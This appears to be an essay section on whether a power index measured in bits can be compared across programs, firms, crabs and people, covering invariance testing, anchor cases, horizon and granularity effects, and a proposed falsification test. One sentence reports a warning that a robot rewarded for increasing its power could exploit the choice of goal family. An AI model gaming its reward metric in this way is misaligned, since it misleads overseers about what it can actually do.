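Personality tests show how poorly a shared indicator can work, even when people and language models answer exactly the same questions, which crabs and firms cannot do. *GYROval* (2026) reports a study by Meyer and colleagues of 56 models and 29 psychological tests. Such tests often include statements with opposite meanings, such as "I am talkative" and "I am quiet". People who agreed more with the first kind agreed less with the second, with correlations between −0.69 and −0.82. Models that agreed with one kind tended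 to agree with the other as well, with correlations between +0.61 and +0.81. Response bias accounted for 9 to 16 per cent of the variance in people's answers and 81 to 90 per cent in the models' answers.

A test can also pass the usual checks and still be unsound. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which researchers gave three language models a questionnaire on five personality traits. The answers lacked the five-trait structure found in people, even where they were consistent enough to pass a standard test of reliability. Configural invariance had failed, so an average score for "extraversion" in these models had no clear meaning.

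Language models also differ from one another. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) compares models that answered questionnaires in place of particular people. When the models received both demographic details and the people's memories of the Covid pandemic, loadings differed significantly on 23 items between gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek V4-Flash, but on none between Gemma-4-31B-it and Qwen 3.5 Plus. "Artificial agents" may therefore be too broad a domain to have a single intercept and loading.

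These studies concern what models write about themselves. Measures of what an agent can do may transfer better across domains because, for example, whether a program opened a door does not depend on how readily it agrees with statements.

### What anchor cases would supply

An anchor case is an agent or task that connects two domains. Examination boards use anchors when they put some of the same questions in two versions of a test to tell whether one version was harder or its candidates were weaker.

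For people and programs, a suitable anchor would be a simulated building with many rooms, locked doors and keys. Researchers would assign each person and program a series of goals from the same list, such as reaching a particular room, and count the successes. The success rates would give the power of each person or program in bits.

The results could then calibrate an index that applies only to programs. Suppose two programs have 1 bit and 4 bits of power in the building, and score 5 and 11 on the index. The loading is (11 − 5)/(4 − 1) = 2, and the intercept is 5 − 2 × 1 = 3. A third program that scores 8 should have (8 − 3)/2 = 2.5 bits, and researchers can check this by putting it in the building. A line can be fitted exactly to any two programs, so the third is the first test of the calibration.

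Anchors of this kind have limits, since a program that can reach every room in the simulation may be unable to open a bank account. Task design also matters, because a program that receives a list of coordinates has an advantage over a person who has to look at a screen. *Position* (2025), which argues against giving AI systems tests designed for humans, uses the psychometrician William Meredith's definition of invariance. Among agents with the same amount of what is being measured, scores must have the same distribution in every group. If the screen slows people down, a person and a program with equal power will tend to get different scores, and the anchor itself will not be invariant.

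A business with one owner and no staff would link people and firms better than a simulated building, where researchers could test a firm's employees but not the firm itself. A florist who runs her own shop is both a person and a firm, so researchers could measure her with the instruments for each. But florists have little power compared with large companies, so researchers would have to extrapolate a long way. If the florists average 3 bits and the loading is wrong by 10 per cent, the estimate for a company with 20 bits will be wrong by about 1.7 bits, or a factor of three in the effective number of goals it can attain.

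Wild animals are the hardest to connect to other domains. An experimenter can train rats to run a maze and have people run a larger copy, but a wild animal's power depends on its territory, its rivals and its knowledge of where to find food, and most of these disappear in a maze. People who gather shellfish compete with crabs on the same shore, so the two share a few goals, but nobody has a task that would compare a crab's whole range of goals with a person's.

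### Goal families and horizons

Anyone who has a model of an agent's situation can calculate the agent's empowerment and individual power directly in bits, but two researchers who use the same formula can still model the situation differently. For their scores to be comparable, which of two agents ranks higher should not depend on arbitrary choices about the goal family, the horizon or the description of outcomes.

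Which agent scores higher can depend on the goal family. Suppose one firm can certainly enter any of 8 markets at home or 2 abroad, and another can certainly enter any of 4 at home or 4 abroad. The first firm scores higher if the family contains only home markets (3 bits to 2), and the second scores higher if it contains only foreign markets (2 bits to 1). Ruiz-Serra and colleagues acknowledge that a different goal family gives different numbers. They also warn that a robot rewarded for increasing individual power could exploit the choice of family, as a student could by choosing the exam questions.

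Changing the horizon, meaning how far ahead researchers look, can reverse which of two arrangements scores higher, even if nothing else changes. In the room with lamps and doors, now with three lamps instead of seven, the arrangement with working lamps allows 4 courses of events over one step, or 2 bits of empowerment, and the one with working doors allows 5, or 2.32 bits. Over two steps, the lamps allow 16 courses of events, or 4 bits, and the doors only 9, or 3.17 bits.

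To compare a mayfly and a firm, researchers could set the time horizon to the same hour for both or to the same fraction of each one's life, and no observation could show which rule is correct. They could instead calculate the scores at many horizons and report that one agent has more power only if it is ahead at all of them. This comparison would be sound but would give only a partial order.

### Splitting an outcome in two

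A more basic difficulty is that the score depends on how finely outcomes are divided. Suppose one courier can deliver a parcel with certainty to any of 4 towns, and another to any of 5. Without discounting, their individual power is log₂ 4 = 2 bits and log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits. Now suppose someone divides each town on the first courier's map into a north side and a south side, either of which she can reach. She then has 8 goals and log₂ 8 = 3 bits, so she scores higher than the second courier without being able to do anything new.

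Dividing the second courier's towns as well would restore the order, with scores of 3 bits and 3.32 bits. The danger is that one map may be more detailed than the other, which is likely when they come from different fields. An ecologist might distinguish forty kinds of soil that an economist would simply call farmland.

More detail can also lower a score. Suppose the first courier can choose the town, but chance decides whether the parcel lands on the north or south side. Each of the 8 goals then has a probability of 1/2. If the exponent ζ is 2, each contributes 1/4, and the sum is 2, so her power falls from 2 bits to 1. With an exponent of 1 it would stay at 2 bits, but the axiom that favours reliable goals requires an exponent above 1. Empowerment stays at 2 bits, because a detail she can't influence carries no information about her actions. It rises to 3 bits if she can choose the side,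 so it also depends on which controllable details the map includes.

Heitzig and Potham were aware of this kind of problem in 2025, when they considered treating each single final state as a goal. They decided against it, partly because such a list "would not behave well under world model refinements", that is, when someone adds detail to the model. In 2026, they considered adding axioms about refinement for C, which measures how well an agent can attain one goal. They thought these would need complicated extra notation, so they chose the simplest suitable formula for C instead. None of their seven axioms for individual power requires the score to stay the same when the model becomes more detailed.

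Appendix E of the 2026 paper gives a formula for their alternative, in which every state in the model is a possible goal. If the model branches like a tree, the power I(s) in state s follows from the power in the next states s′:

2^I(s) = 1 + γ^ζ × Σ Pr(s′)^ζ × 2^I(s′),

where Pr(s′) is the probability of getting to s′ next if the agent tries to, and the 1 counts the state the agent is already in.

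Scores from this formula still depend on the level of detail. Without discounting, the courier with 4 towns has log₂(1 + 4) = 2.32 bits and the courier with 5 has log₂(1 + 5) = 2.58. Dividing the first courier's 4 towns into 8 parts raises her score to log₂(1 + 8) = 3.17 bits, which reverses the order as before.

How finely a model divides time also matters. Suppose a prisoner has no choices and must wait a day. If the model treats the day as one step, it has two states, and he has log₂ 2 = 1 bit. If it treats the day as 24 hourly steps, it has 25 states, all of which he is certain to reach, and he has log₂ 25 ≈ 4.6 bits. Discounting would reduce this increase but not remove it. Heitzig and Potham list the model's level of detail and the choice of goals among the possible sources of error.

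Weights could solve part of the problem. Suppose each town has a weight of 1, and anyone who divides a town must also divide its weight. The first courier then has 8 goals of weight 1/2, which add up to 4, so her power stays at 2 bits. Heitzig and Potham suggest a similar change for a different purpose, replacing the plain sum over goals with an average based on beliefs about which goals a person has. But using weights means giving up the axiom that all goals count equally. Weights also do not help when chance decides the side of town, because her power would then fall to 0 bits. Someone would also have to decide how much weight a town gets compared with a kind of soil.

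### How strict the requirement should be

Questionnaires often fail the test of scalar invariance, and psychologists have developed less demanding methods. With partial invariance, they hold the loadings and intercepts of some questions equal across groups and let those of others differ. The alignment method lets every loading and intercept differ, then estimates the group averages and spreads that leave most of them nearly equal across groups and a few very different.

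Both methods depend on which questions researchers trust. Suppose four questions all have loadings of 1, and group B scores higher than group A by 0.2 on three of them and by 1.0 on the fourth. Researchers could reasonably conclude that B's true lead is 0.2 and that the fourth question is biased. If two questions gave 0.2 and two gave 1.0, the scores alone could not show which pair was biased. Crabs and firms share too few indicators for even this kind of comparison.

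Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023) think that psychologists worry too much about invariance. In *Non-invariance?*, they argue that many failed invariance tests result from the arithmetic of scales with fixed ends. On a scale from 0 to 1, a group that averages 0.5 can have a standard deviation as high as 0.5, but a group that averages 0.95 cannot exceed about 0.22. That group's answers have little room to vary together, so the questions seem to work differently even if everyone understands them the same way. Welzel and colleagues conclude that failing the test does not show a difference in meaning. They prefer to judge an index by how well it relates to other things it should predict.

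The same arithmetic applies to power, because success rates also lie between 0 and 1. A crab that wins 95 per cent of its fights looks almost equal to one that wins 99 per cent, but their odds of winning are 19 to 1 and 99 to 1.

Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, reply that statistical methods for ordered answers can deal with the ends of a scale. They also object that checking an index against other variables already assumes that its scores are comparable. To see why this matters, suppose that in both domains of the reversal example, each unit of power raises an agent's chance of surviving the year by 10 percentage points. Each point on the index then goes with a rise of 10 percentage points in domain A and 5 in domain B, so a researcher might wrongly conclude that power matters half as much in B. The correlation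 between index and survival would not reveal the mistake, because changing the intercept or loading leaves a correlation the same if the loading stays positive and the scores contain no error. The index could predict survival perfectly within each domain and still give the higher score to the agent with half the power.

Researchers also disagree about how an index relates to what it measures. The quantity may cause the indicators, as an infection causes fever and a cough, or the indicators may make up the quantity, as rent and food make up the cost of living. Indicators of the second kind need not rise and fall together, so the usual tests of invariance don't suit them. According to Meuleman and colleagues, Welzel's group treats its index of values as the second kind without enough theoretical support. The index of national capability, which averages six shares of world resources, is also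 of the second kind. Researchers can choose the shares and their weights, but that choice alone gives no reason to think that a similar index for firms would measure the same thing.

Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert (2023), in *Against the Mainstream*, restate their case with a mathematical proof that differences in group averages produce failures of invariance on such scales. Even if they are right, an inconclusive test gives no evidence that two scores are comparable, so researchers would still need a reason to treat a crab's 3 and a firm's 3 as equal.

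Experiments are a more direct way to judge the tests. *Measurement Invariance Testing Works* reports an experiment in which people answered questions about free will and then about either the meaning of life or a nonsense concept called "gavagai". A useful test should detect that the meaning-of-life questions and the gavagai questions measure different things, and the study concludes that the tests work. A similar check for power would include a decoy, such as an index built from a firm's telephone number, to see whether the method rejects it.

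*The mismeasure of culture* traces the strict standards to worries about fairness in high-stakes tests of individuals, and argues that these standards rarely suit research that compares cultures. This is a good reason to match the standard to the claim. Each domain can keep its own index if researchers claim only that firms and crabs both gain power, but they need either metric invariance or known loadings to claim that a firm has gained twice as much as a crab.

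### A test that could fail

Researchers who believe in a common scale could test it in a way that could prove them wrong. Before collecting any data, they would publish the list of goals, the horizon, the level of detail, the exponent ζ, the formulas that turn each instrument's readings into bits, and the error of each instrument.

Each domain would need two instruments with different sources of error, in the hands of separate teams:

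- For programs, one team assigns each program every goal on the list and counts the successes. The other predicts the success rates from the program's design and a map of its surroundings, without running it.
- For firms, one team uses records of how often similar firms obtained licences, loans and premises. The other asks banks, suppliers and landlords what they would agree to.
- For crabs, one team moves food and shelters around and watches which ones a crab can reach. The other calculates its chances from its speed, its strength and the positions of its rivals.

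If each instrument has a standard error of 0.3 bits, the difference between their readings of the same agent has a standard error of √(0.3² + 0.3²), or about 0.42 bits. If the stated errors are right, fewer than one agent in 20 should have readings more than 0.85 bits apart. With 20 agents in a domain, four or more such gaps would occur by chance only about 1 per cent of the time, so the researchers could agree in advance to count four or more as a failure. The agents should also cover a range of several bits, because two instruments that gave every firm about 3 bits would agree without showing much about how the firms differ.

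The pattern of a failure would help explain it. If one instrument reads about 1 bit higher than the other for every firm, its intercept is probably wrong. If the two agree on small firms but diverge on large ones, a loading is probably wrong. The researchers could then correct the formula, but they would have to test the corrected version on new firms.

Agreement within each domain would not be enough, because both instruments for firms could share an error that neither instrument for programs has. The researchers would therefore also measure 20 people who run businesses alone, using the instruments for people and the instruments for firms on the same list of goals. If a florist has 3 bits of power as a person, she should have about 3 bits as a firm. The test would again fail if four or more gaps exceeded the limit. People and programs could be compared in the simulated building. Crabs would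 have no such link to another domain, so their scores could pass the tests within their own domain but could not be placed on the common scale.

Finally, the researchers would repeat the calculations with a longer horizon and with more detail in one domain than in another. If a program had more power than a florist in the original calculations but less in the new ones, the scale would have failed, even if the instruments agreed closely.
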